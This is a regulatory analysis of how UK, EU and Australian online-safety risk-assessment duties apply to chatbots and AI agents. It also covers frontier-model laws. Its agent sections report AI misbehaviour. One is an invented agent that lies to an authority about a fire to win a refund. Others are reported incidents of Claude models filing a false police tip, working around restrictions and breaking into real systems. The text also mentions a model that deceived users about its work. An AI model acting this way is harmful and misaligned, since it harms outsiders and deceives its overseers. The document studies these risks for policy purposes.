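| Who answers for it | A named person, with the names of whoever completed and approved it | The company's management body, which must approve its policies on risk | Whoever provides or controls the service |
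| How long the company keeps it | Old versions for three years, or longer if that is company policy | Supporting documents for at least three years | Six years |
| Who sees it | Ofcom on request; some of the most widely used services must send it in and publish a summary | The Commission and the national regulator; the public gets a version without confidential details | eSafety, within 30 days of a request |
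| Maximum penalty | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | 6% of worldwide turnover for a breach, 1% for ignoring a request or giving false information | A$109 million or up to 5% of global revenue for failing to carry out an assessment |

The UK has the most detailed rules. Section 23 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires a written record of "all aspects" of every risk assessment, and Ofcom's *Record-Keeping and Review Guidance* (2026) explains what the record should contain. The company records a risk rating for each of 18 kinds of priority illegal content, with its evidence and reasoning. If it has taken an existing safeguard into account, it must explain how the safeguard works and how it affected the rating, so simply stating that it has filters does not justify a low rating.

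In the children's record, the company also has to show how it assessed features "which affect how much children use the service". A companion chatbot sending the first message is an obvious example. The UK's children's duties depend on harmful content, so this may be one of the few places where a company has to document a feature that encourages dependence.

Ofcom also expects companies to keep earlier versions of their risk assessments. For example, a company that rates a risk as low in March and then, after a scandal, as high in June must still keep the March version.

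### Explaining a departure from a code

A company that adopts a measure from one of Ofcom's codes need only describe the measure, identify the code and give the date the measure took effect. A company that prefers its own solution must record which recommended measures it left out, what it did instead, how that meets the duty, and how it considered free expression and privacy. It must also state whether its alternatives cover each relevant area that the Act lists, such as feature design, moderation and staff policies. A company that hired more moderators instead of changing a dangerous feature would have to record that choice.

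This is sensible, but it gives companies another reason to stay with the codes, whose measures take only a few lines to record.

A good explanation of an alternative safeguard is not enough if the safeguard doesn't work. Ofcom points out in its *Investigation into TikTok's compliance with duties to protect children* that alternative measures must be capable of meeting the duty. Its research had suggested that age inference, which TikTok uses to estimate users' ages, may sometimes miss a significant proportion of children.

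### What Ofcom found in the first year

Ofcom collected 104 risk assessment records in 2025, 72 on illegal content and 32 on children, according to *What Ofcom’s Year 1 Reviews Reveal About Year 2 OSA Risk Assessments*, a blog post by Resolver, which sells compliance services. The records totalled more than 10,000 pages, an average of nearly 100 pages each.

Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) reported "notable issues" with both the assessments and the records. Two law firm publications, Wiggin's *What can we learn* and Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety*, describe the problems in more detail, as does *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector* by the trade body techUK (Wired-Gov, 2025). The last column of this table applies each criticism to a chatbot.

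| What Ofcom criticised | What it wants | The same mistake with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 69 of the 104 records named nobody as responsible | A named person, and signs that the findings reached senior managers | "The safety team" owns the assessment |
| Little analysis of risks from design, such as encrypted messaging or recommendations | An assessment of each feature that could add risk | Nothing about memory or role play |
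| Lists of safeguards, with no evidence that they work and no plan to monitor them | An explanation of how each one reduces a particular harm, and regular checks | "We use an output filter", with no error rate |
| Low ratings based on a lack of evidence | A cautious rating when the company does not know | "No complaints about self-harm", although the chats are private |
| One rating for several harms | A separate rating for each | Suicide and eating disorders assessed together |
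| Reliance on the ages that users declare | A cautious estimate of how many children use the service | Counting every user who ticked "over 18" as an adult |

The missing names matter because an assessment that nobody is responsible for is unlikely to have been used to delay a launch. Resolver reports that only 56% of the illegal content records showed that the company had reported the findings through appropriate governance channels.

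Molly Rose Foundation's *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025) points out that no platform rated itself as high risk for suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorder content, and one major platform rated itself as low risk for every harm it analysed. Yet in research the charity cites, more than a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen such content on six of the largest sites in the previous week. Some platforms surely deserved their low ratings, but it's hard to believe that they all did.

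Ofcom praised a video games company that had rated its risk of illegal hate speech as high even after accounting for its moderation. The company based this rating on its size and the number of reports about voice chat. This suggests that admitting to a high residual risk could also count in a chatbot company's favour.

### How Snapchat's assessment changed

Ofcom told 11 platforms that it had serious concerns, and all of them sent revised assessments or extra information. Ofcom asked five to reconsider their risk ratings. Of the 11, it put only Snapchat through "compliance remediation", a formal last chance to improve before enforcement.

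Ofcom thought Snapchat's first revision of its assessment still understated how likely illegal content was, and told the company it was considering enforcement action. Snapchat agreed to redo the whole assessment, including the rating for every harm, and Ofcom announced in January 2026 that the ratings had changed "across the board". More of the measures in Ofcom's codes apply to services with higher ratings, so the revision should affect what Snapchat has to do.

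Ofcom did all this without first proving that a particular user had come to harm, which is how a safety-by-design duty should work. But its announcement gave neither the old ratings nor the new ones, so outsiders cannot judge the size of the change. A better assessment also doesn't make anyone safer until the company acts on it. In May, Snap agreed to adopt all the grooming prevention measures that Ofcom's codes recommend, according to Ofcom (2026). Ofcom presented this as a response to its public demands in March, though the new risk ratings may have made it harder for Snap to refuse.

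### The second round, and Instagram Instants

On 1 April 2026 Ofcom demanded a second round of assessments. *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (Ofcom, 2026) describes legally binding requests for 30 companies to submit more than 70 assessments, covering 43 services, by 31 July. Ofcom does not appear to have published overall results yet.

Ofcom said it would check whether companies assess AI features before adding them, according to Global Dating Insights' *Ofcom Online Safety Bulletin December 2025* (2025). Six large services have since promised to notify Ofcom when they update their assessments before a significant change, although TikTok said it would do so "where required". The Online Safety Act does not require this notice.

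The most informative case from this period concerns Instants, a feature for sending disappearing pictures that Instagram launched in May 2026. On 6 October, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Instagram's owner, Meta, had adequately assessed the feature's risks before launching it. Many users had sent pictures by accident because the feature shares a photo as soon as they take it, according to The News International's *UK regulator probes Meta over child safety risks in Instagram's 'Instants' feature* (2026). Loupia (2026) reports in *Instagram : le Royaume-Uni enquête sur les risques de la fonction Instants* that Meta replied that it had carried out the assessment and told Ofcom before the launch.

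If Meta is right about that, the case will depend on the quality of the assessment. Companies that deploy AI would learn from a ruling how much testing Ofcom expects before a launch. Ofcom's guidance already gives adding a functionality as an example of a change likely to be significant, so a chatbot company that adds memory should expect to need an assessment. The guidance is less helpful for a company that replaces the model but leaves the features unchanged.

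Companies that produce no document have sometimes received small fines. Ofcom fined the file-sharing service Im.ge £20,000 for ignoring two requests, one of which asked for its risk assessment record (Mondaq's *December online safety roundup*). A company could lose less by paying a fine that small than by handing over a damaging record. But Ofcom also ordered Im.ge to provide the information, and the Act makes it a crime to knowingly give Ofcom false information.

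### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU requires every very large platform and search engine to pay for an independent audit each year, a check the UK does not routinely require. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. If the opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to say how it will act on the auditor's recommendations or explain why it will not follow them. It must publish the risk report and the audit within three months of receiving the audit.

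Unlike a member of the public, an auditor can ask for internal data and interview staff. But the company chooses and pays the auditor. The Act limits this conflict of interest by banning fees that depend on the result and excluding auditors who have recently sold the company other services related to the audit. Even so, an auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

Audits have revealed little so far about standalone generative AI. The duties covering ChatGPT do not begin until January 2027, so its first audit is still to come. Until then, auditors can examine generative AI only as part of another service, such as a social network. The Grok case suggests that this is not a reliable safeguard, because X left Grok out of all three of its annual risk reports even though the law also required yearly audits.

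The Commission does not have to accept a company's report or its auditor's opinion. In its preliminary findings against Temu in July 2025, it objected that the shopping platform had relied on general information about the industry instead of evidence about its own marketplace. A chatbot company could make the same mistake by citing the developer's published tests of a model without testing its own product.

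### What a deployer can get from the developer

A deployer that licenses a model needs information that only the developer has. Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to provide some of it since August 2025. They must write technical documentation for regulators, write a separate, shorter set for companies that build the model into their own systems, and publish a summary of the training data. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

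The EU's code of practice for these models includes a Model Documentation Form, which shows what information goes to regulators and what goes to deployers. Developers that sign this part of the code normally have 14 days to answer a deployer's request for further information. They keep old versions of the form for ten years after the model's release. In 2025 Meta declined to sign the code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but Article 53 still applies to both companies.

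Many developers also publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities, risks and test results, when they release a model.

| Information | Regulators, on request | Deployers, under Article 53 | System cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses, usage policy and release date | Yes | Yes | Usually some of it |
| Types and sources of training data, and how the developer selected and cleaned it | Yes | Yes | Usually a short description |
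| How the developer checked for unsuitable data sources | Yes | Not listed | Sometimes |
| Results of the developer's tests | Yes | Not listed | Yes, for the tests it chooses to publish |
| How the model behaves inside the deployer's product | No | No | No |

The third and fourth rows show serious gaps. A deployer may learn where the training data came from without learning how the developer looked for child abuse images in it. The deployer also has no clear right to know how often the model encouraged self-harm in tests. It could argue that it needs those results because Article 53 requires the documentation to give deployers a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations". A developer could reply that the Act's detailed list of contents does not mention them.

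The public summary of training data helps only a little. A large developer lists the top 10% of the web domains it collected data from, by amount of content. A deployer could search the list for forums that promote starvation, but small forums will probably not be on it.

Developers that release a model under a free and open licence, and publish its weights and basic details, do not owe deployers this documentation unless the model is among the most capable. Deployers that run downloaded weights may therefore have less information than other deployers, even though they have more control over safety.

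System cards fill some of these gaps, but they describe the model under the developer's test conditions. The homework chatbot in the next example has its own system instructions, is popular with 13-year-olds and often has long conversations, any of which could change the results. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so a low failure rate on single questions may not hold after 200 messages. A developer may also test its own app, with filters that a deployer does not get when it licenses the model.

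A deployer can ask the developer for more in its contract, such as advance warning of model changes, notice of newly discovered dangers and confidential access to test results. A large customer might get all of these, but a start-up will usually have to accept the developer's standard terms and run its own tests.

### The file for a homework chatbot

Suppose a company with 20 staff offers a homework chatbot that 200,000 pupils aged 11 to 17 use each month. The company licenses a model that runs on the developer's servers. Because the chatbot searches the web, it is a search service under the UK's Online Safety Act.

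| Document | Question it answers | Evidence it cites |
|---|---|---|
| Children's access assessment | Do children use the service? | Contracts with schools, and Ofcom's finding that eight in ten UK children use chatbots |
| Model file | What does the company know about the model, and what is missing? | Article 53 documentation, the system card, the contract and a list of the developer's unanswered questions |
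| Illegal content risk assessment | Could the chatbot produce or lead pupils to illegal material? | A rating for each of the 18 kinds, with search tests for each |
| Children's risk assessment | How could it harm a child without breaking the law? | Separate ratings for each harm, results by age group, and data on late-night use |
| Test report | How often do the safeguards fail? | 3,000 test conversations about food and weight, with the prompts and the scoring rules |
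| Decision log | What did the company change, and who decided? | Dated minutes in which the head of safety postponed the memory feature |
| Record of measures | Which code measures are in place, and where does the company differ? | The date of each measure, and reasons for any alternative |
| Change log | What has changed since the last assessment? | Model versions, old system instructions and the results of repeat tests |
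| Monitoring report | Do the safeguards still work? | Complaints, filter statistics and a monthly rerun of the tests |

Ofcom's *Illegal content duties record keeping template* would help the company with the illegal content assessment and the record of measures. The test report takes more work, and the rest of the file depends heavily on it.

Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice in six of the 3,000 test conversations, a failure rate of 0.2%. If 2% of the 200,000 pupils have one conversation of the kind tested each month, that makes 4,000 conversations and about eight dangerous replies. Because this estimate rests on only six failures, the true monthly number of dangerous replies could plausibly be from three to 17, even if the tests closely resemble what pupils write.

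A smaller test could seriously mislead the company, even if it found no failures. When a test finds no failures in *n* attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 100 test conversations, that is 3%, or 120 dangerous replies a month. Ofcom accepts a risk rating of "negligible" only when evidence shows that a harm is impossible or extremely unlikely, so this test would not justify that rating.

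Suppose the developer then releases a new version of the model. The company runs the same 3,000 conversations and finds 21 failures, which implies about 28 dangerous replies a month. It stays on the old version, adjusts its filter and tests again before switching. It records all of this, with dates, in its change log. If Ofcom investigates, the log will be much better evidence than a policy stating that the company "regularly reviews model performance".

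The company can reuse most of the file elsewhere. The test report, for example, would support the claims about safeguards that the Australian draft requires. The company is far too small to need a systemic risk report under the Digital Services Act.

The file will contain sensitive material, so the company should use invented test conversations where it can and remove names from real ones. It should keep the six failures in the file even though a court may see them, because a record showing that the company found and reduced a risk is usually easier to defend than one showing that it never looked.

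### Does paperwork reward form over safety?

The Molly Rose Foundation argues that platforms "systematically" played down their risks in the first year of UK assessments, and that Ofcom tacitly endorsed most of the ratings by asking only five platforms to reconsider. In a letter to Ofcom about Meta, Molly Rose Foundation (2025) complained of a culture in which safety by design is a "tick-box undertaking". It argued that an adequate assessment would have captured risks that Meta was by then "rushing to close". On that reasoning, a hurried fix can be evidence of a poor earlier assessment.

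Companies have an incentive to play down their risks, and regulators may not follow up with one that submits 100 reassuring pages. Paperwork is also hardest for small companies. Nomi, with a staff of seven, would struggle to produce 100 pages of decent quality, while a large company can hire a law firm.

The Molly Rose Foundation reports that Ofcom was relaxed about Meta using generative AI to write its risk assessments, provided they were "suitable and sufficient". Ofcom's position is defensible, since a clear assessment based on real tests is useful even if AI drafts it. But a long, fluent assessment used to be at least weak evidence that someone had spent time thinking about the risks, and a chatbot can now write one in a few minutes.

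The best argument for requiring written risk assessments is that regulators need something to check. Ofcom could challenge Snapchat's view of its risks because Snapchat had to write it down. The European Commission could compare Temu's assessment with what the Commission's mystery shoppers bought. Without these documents, both companies could have changed their account of what they knew to fit whatever the regulator found.

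This reply works only if regulators check. Ofcom said in May 2026 that it was exploring two powers that would help it verify what companies tell it. One lets it require an audit by an independent expert, and the other lets it watch remotely as a company's moderation, algorithms and age checks operate. Either would suit chatbots well. An inspector could rerun the homework company's 3,000 conversations and see whether the failure rate was close to 0.2%.

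There is not yet good evidence that written assessments make children safer. The share of UK children who saw harmful content barely changed in the months after the children's duties began, but many of the assessments from that period were poor, so this is weak evidence about what good ones could do. For now, the Molly Rose Foundation is probably right about the first year's paperwork, but the remedy is to demand testable claims. A regulator could check "our filter misses one dangerous reply in 500" in an afternoon, but can do very little with "robust safeguards are in place".

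## Could these duties cover AI agents?

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages, buying goods or running code. The UK, EU and Australian laws cover agents only in part. Lawmakers wrote them mainly for services that show people harmful material, and an agent can do serious harm without showing anyone anything.

### What changes when a system acts

On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to people who pay $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots had previously required a $100 plan and first became available in the UK and the European Economic Area that day. A Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through the accounts its user connects. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that detects a price cut on a TV its user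 recently bought, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

Dangerous diet advice from a chatbot usually puts the person reading it at risk, but an email sent by an agent may harm a recipient who may never have used the agent or agreed to its terms. When the technology journalist Casey Newton tried a Dot, OpenAI's AI agent for work, at launch, it turned down a radio show's request because of a clash in his diary, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). If the diary had been wrong, the show would have lost a guest for no reason.

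An AI agent can also cause harm by making a purchase, deleting files or breaking into a system, and a filter that looks for dangerous words may miss these actions. For example, the command that deletes a folder of family photos is the same whether or not the user wanted them deleted.

Agents also act through other companies' services. Dots can sign in to websites with stored passwords (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*), so a shop may not know that software is using a customer's account. United Airlines has said it will block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its site (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*).

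### A refund request that goes wrong

Suppose a shop refuses to refund a £300 TV, and the TV's owner tells an AI agent to get her money back. The agent emails the shop twice without success. It then files an online report with a product safety authority, falsely claiming that the TV caught fire and burned a child, and sends the shop a copy. The owner neither asked for the report nor saw it. The authority sends an inspector, the shop stops selling that model for a week, and the owner gets her £300.

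The agent has completed its task, but the shop has lost sales and the authority has wasted an inspector's time that it could have spent on a real fire.

| | UK: Online Safety Act | EU: Digital Services Act | Australia: September draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the agent covered? | Probably, if it searches the web | Only as part of a very large service | Probably |
| Is the harm listed? | Probably not, unless the user intended fraud | Only if false reports became a large-scale problem | Doubtful |
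| Is a duty breached? | Probably not | Not by one report, but possibly by failing to assess the risk | Not by one report, but possibly by failing to assess the risk |

In the UK, an agent that searches several websites could count as a search service. But a search service's safety duties concern what people encounter through search results, and the agent sent its false report straight to the authority. The Act also defines harm as physical or psychological, which leaves out lost sales.

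Fraud is a priority offence under the Act, and it requires dishonesty. For content made by software, such as the agent's lie to get a refund, dishonesty is judged under section 192 by the state of mind of the person assumed to control the software. The TV's owner was asleep when the agent lied. Fraud would be much easier to establish if she had told it to lie, and a user-to-user service has a duty to reduce the risk of people using it to commit fraud. The Act therefore deals better with people who misuse an agent than with an agent that goes wrong on its own.

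In the EU, a start-up has no duty to assess the systemic risks of its agent. Dots are a feature of ChatGPT, so OpenAI will have to assess them if its duties for ChatGPT extend beyond search, which is unsettled. Those duties start about a month after Dots arrived in the EU, so OpenAI could launch them there without assessing their risks first.

Many false reports could be a systemic risk, even if one is not. Suppose an agent handles 5 million refund requests a month, and one in 10,000 ends in a false report, for a total of 500. Spread across hundreds of authorities, these would be a nuisance. If they all went to one authority that normally receives 2,000 reports a month, they would make up a fifth of the reports it received, and it might well miss a real danger.

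### Does "material or conduct" cover an agent's actions?

The Australian draft comes closest to covering the refund case. An agent's website or app is probably a "designated internet service", and Lander & Rogers also read the draft as covering AI generation services. It is harder to fit the refund case within the harms the draft covers.

Under section 25E of the Australian Government's September draft, material or conduct can cause harm "whether or not engaged in or experienced by a user". The word "experienced" helps the shop because it means the victim need not have used the agent.

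"Engaged in" is harder to interpret. The drafters may have been thinking of people outside a service, such as a man who stalks his former partner using details from a website he never joined. But the literal wording also covers conduct by something that is not a user, such as an AI agent. A company could argue that only people can engage in conduct. That argument seems weak when the company built the software to act on people's behalf, and a court could treat the agent's actions as the company's own.

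Parliament's later amendment on companion chatbots supports the broader reading, since it treats a chatbot's behaviour as a possible source of harm. But a company could argue that Parliament needed the amendment's special wording because "conduct" did not already include what software does. Whether it does matters a great deal for a deletion or a break-in, but very little for the false report, because a written report is "material" whoever or whatever wrote it.

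The list of harms is a bigger obstacle. Section 25E explains how harm can arise but adds nothing to the list. The closest item is material or conduct that "encourages, promotes, incites or provides instruction for" a criminal offence. A chatbot that explains how to break into a company's network clearly fits, but an agent that breaks in by itself has not encouraged or instructed anybody. The natural reading therefore has the absurd result that the law covers explaining the break-in but not carrying it out.

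Another item covers conduct "intended to cause serious harm by menacing or harassing an individual". That might help a shopkeeper who runs the business alone, but eSafety would have to show intent to cause serious harm, and the agent's task was only to get a refund.

The minister could close this gap without a new Act, because the draft allows additions to the list for conduct that may cause serious harm. Unauthorised access and false reports by AI agents would be sensible additions.

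Until then, eSafety's best tool is probably the risk assessment. It must cover all reasonably foreseeable risks and everyone they may affect, not only the company's users. The company must then take "effective measures as necessary to address those assessments". Read broadly, this requires the company to act on every foreseeable risk, including the risk of false reports, but a narrower reading, closer to UTS's criticism of the draft, covers only the listed harms. The wording of the final Act may differ.

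Even on the generous reading, a single false report would not be enough to establish a breach. The Australian Government's *Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026) says that companies will not be liable for individual instances of harmful content or activity, but that frequent instances, or a failure to deal with them properly, may be evidence of a breach. A company that learned of 500 false reports a month and changed nothing would be at serious risk of being found in breach.

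### The incidents of 2026

A case similar to the invented one has already happened. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

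Anthropic (2026) disclosed a wider group of such actions on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had acted on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

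Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier, more alarming incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

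Meta confirmed a break-in similar to Anthropic's during testing, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google also confirmed one, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

People made the configuration mistake, and it would be unfair to blame the models for everything that followed. But a model that continues despite signs that its targets are real is also dangerous in a product, where the targets are always real.

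None of the three laws clearly covers these incidents. The laws put duties on companies that offer services to people, but in these incidents the companies were testing or using their own models. Avoiding Claude would not have protected the Philadelphia police. UK workplace law does not have this gap, because section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act requires employers to protect people they do not employ, such as a pedestrian passing a building site.

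### What a company should record before launch

Companies that offer agents should be able to foresee these risks. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which covers a web-browsing agent released in January 2025, already listed mistakes that are hard to reverse, harmful requests from users, and prompt injection, in which instructions hidden on a website mislead the agent. Since the news from Philadelphia, these companies should also foresee false reports to public bodies.

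For Anthropic's hacking tests, the useful record would have come before the tests, not before a launch. It should have shown how staff checked that the models had no route to the internet, what would make them stop a test, and who would warn an outsider if something escaped. An assessment for the refund agent should cover at least these points:

- It should list the accounts, websites and public forms that the agent can reach, and the actions there that nobody can undo.
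- It should identify people who could suffer harm without using the agent, including shop staff and the authority's inspectors.
- It should report what the agent does when honest methods fail. The company could build a copy of a shop's website that refuses every refund, then count how often the agent lies or works around a restriction.
- It should report whether the agent describes its own work truthfully. OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*.
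- It should explain how the company would discover a false report, and how soon it would tell the recipient.

The third point needs the most work, because the company learns almost nothing from a test in which the shop pays the refund at once. Even in a good test, if the agent made no false reports in 1,000 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. For the agent with 5 million refund requests a month, that would be 15,000 false reports a month. The company therefore also needs safeguards that work when the model behaves badly.

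The company would have to repeat the tests when the model changes, which may happen often with an agent. In November, OpenAI began to route some of Dots' tasks to models that use less computing power, Forlini reports. Such a model might order groceries just as well but be more likely to lie when a shop refuses a refund.

Outsiders currently struggle to check any of this. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a public MIT-hosted database of agents, lists an earlier OpenAI agent's compliance with existing standards as "unsure".

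### Safeguards that suit agents

The most reliable way to stop an agent from misusing a power is not to give it that power. An agent requesting a refund needs to read one receipt and write to one shop, not delete emails or contact the police. But many websites offer only a full login, so an agent that signs in with its user's password can do nearly everything the user can. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, who noticed the same problem when she considered hiring a human assistant. She was struck by "how few of our existing structures support intermediate permissions".

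OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes an example of a narrow permission, a payment system that lets an agent pay without access to the user's card details. Constantin explains that the card network issues a substitute card number after the user approves a purchase. A confused or hijacked agent therefore cannot leak the user's own card number. This is close to elimination in the hierarchy of controls.

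In the other half of the system, the user confirms each purchase by reviewing the items, the total and the card, then approving with a check such as a fingerprint scan. This should prevent many unwanted purchases, but it works only if people read what they approve. Someone who gets 20 requests a day will soon start tapping "yes" without looking. The Commission made a similar complaint about TikTok's screen-time reminders.

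Companies should therefore ask for confirmation only before actions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as payments, deletions and messages to public bodies. The request also has to show what the agent will do. A prompt to approve "continue with refund request" would not have told the TV's owner about the invented fire. She needed to see the recipient and the exact wording of the message.

A second program can check actions that the user does not see. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists "a separate check before dots act" among its safeguards. In the refund case, such a check could compare the report with the owner's instructions and her emails to the shop. None of these mentions a fire, so the check should block the report.

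Some checks can be much simpler. Before an agent automatically opens a web address, OpenAI checks whether an independent index of public pages already contains that exact address. If not, the agent has to try another site or the user gets a warning. This makes it harder for a malicious page to steal private information by hiding it in a link, even if the agent doesn't recognise the trick.

Logs help people find and correct an agent's mistakes, though they do not prevent the first one. OpenAI's payment system records each approval. A full log should also show what the agent sent, to whom and under which instruction. The software that carries out the actions should write the log, since a model's own account may be false. The recipient also needs some way to trace an action. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Dots will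 soon have their own email addresses. This could make it easier for a shop to tell that a message came from software, but it may also make it easier for agents to contact strangers.

Spending limits become more important as agents stop asking users to confirm purchases. OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. A limit of £50 a week caps what the user can lose, but it wouldn't stop an agent from sending a false report, which costs nothing. Agents also need other limits, such as a maximum number of messages to new recipients each day.

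Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Infocomm Media Development Authority, 2026) already recommends limiting agents' access to tools and data and requiring human approval at significant points. Ofcom, eSafety and the Commission could ask for the same measures in risk assessments, at least for the agents their laws cover.

### Would consumer law work better?

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, does not have to fit an agent into a category of online service. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began that summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios,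 *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* has a section headed "You're always in control". If a Dot sent a public body a report that its user never saw, the FTC could ask whether that promise was true without having to decide whether software can engage in "conduct".

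A company can reduce its exposure to deception claims by promising less, but unfairness claims are harder to avoid. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. If the authority fined the TV's owner for a false report, she could fairly say she had no chance to prevent it.

Consumer law does much less for the other victims. The FTC has sometimes treated small businesses as consumers, so the shop might get some help, but neither the product safety authority nor the Philadelphia police were consumers on any ordinary reading. For incidents during testing, the FTC's strongest case might be that a company had misled its customers about how safe its models were, which is only indirectly related to the harm.

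The FTC also usually acts after something has gone wrong, and its general power doesn't require companies to assess an agent before launch. But the FTC can impose such a duty on one company at a time. Its privacy and data security settlements have often required a company to run a safety programme and pay for outside assessments for up to 20 years. A similar order for an agent could be more detailed than anything in the three online safety laws, but it would bind only the company the FTC had already acted against.

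## Could these duties cover catastrophic risks from frontier models?

Online safety duties could cover only some of the ways a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) might cause a catastrophe. If a public chatbot helped someone grow a dangerous virus, the UK's rules on terrorism content might apply. From January 2027, the Digital Services Act will also require OpenAI to consider threats to public health and security from ChatGPT. But neither law clearly covers a model stolen from its developer's servers, or one that escapes its developer's control before release. Separate laws for frontier developers deal with those dangers, using much the same method.

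### The same method, with less evidence

Safety-by-design laws and frontier-model laws both require a company to assess a product before release, reduce the risks, record its reasoning and reassess after significant changes. Frontier-model laws place their main duties on the developer, because only the developer controls training and guards the original weights.

Estimating likelihood is much harder. The company behind the homework chatbot could run 3,000 test conversations and count the dangerous replies, but catastrophes that have not happened provide no cases to count. Suppose developers have released 20 models of roughly equal ability without a disaster. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true risk per release could still be as high as 14%. The record is even less informative about a more capable model.

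Smaller incidents help, but developers can miss them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three break-ins by Claude models. That search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That is fairly reassuring, although Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the first stage of this larger search.

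Some failures are also irreversible. TikTok could withdraw its rewards programme, but a developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, and nobody can recall a virus once it has spread. Monitoring after launch is therefore less useful, and the assessment before release matters more. Some dangers, such as theft of the weights, can arise before release, so the developer needs to assess them before its own staff start using the model.

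### What the EU, California and New York require

The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale dangers from the most capable general-purpose models, a narrower meaning than the term has in the Digital Services Act. Two American states, California and New York, have passed laws on "catastrophic risk" (SB 53 and the RAISE Act).

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
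|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Computing power used in training | More than 10²⁵ operations, though the Commission can designate other models | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the main duties | Any developer of such a model | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
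| Main documents | Technical documentation and, under the code of practice, a safety framework and a report on each model | A public safety framework, a public report on each model, and summaries for the state of risks from internal use | A public safety framework and a public report on each model |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
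| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

The computing used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, was well above the EU's threshold but well below the American one, which is ten times higher. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, which gives roughly 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵, operations. A fixed threshold also becomes a worse guide to danger as developers learn to get more ability from the same amount of computing.

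Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from hackers. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice, which is voluntary, turns these duties into a procedure:

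1. The developer writes a framework that defines levels of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and the safeguards each level needs.
2. For each model, it considers at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
3. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is.
4. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. If not, it must not go ahead with the release.
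5. It explains the decision in a report to the Commission's AI Office, and updates the report when the model or the evidence changes.

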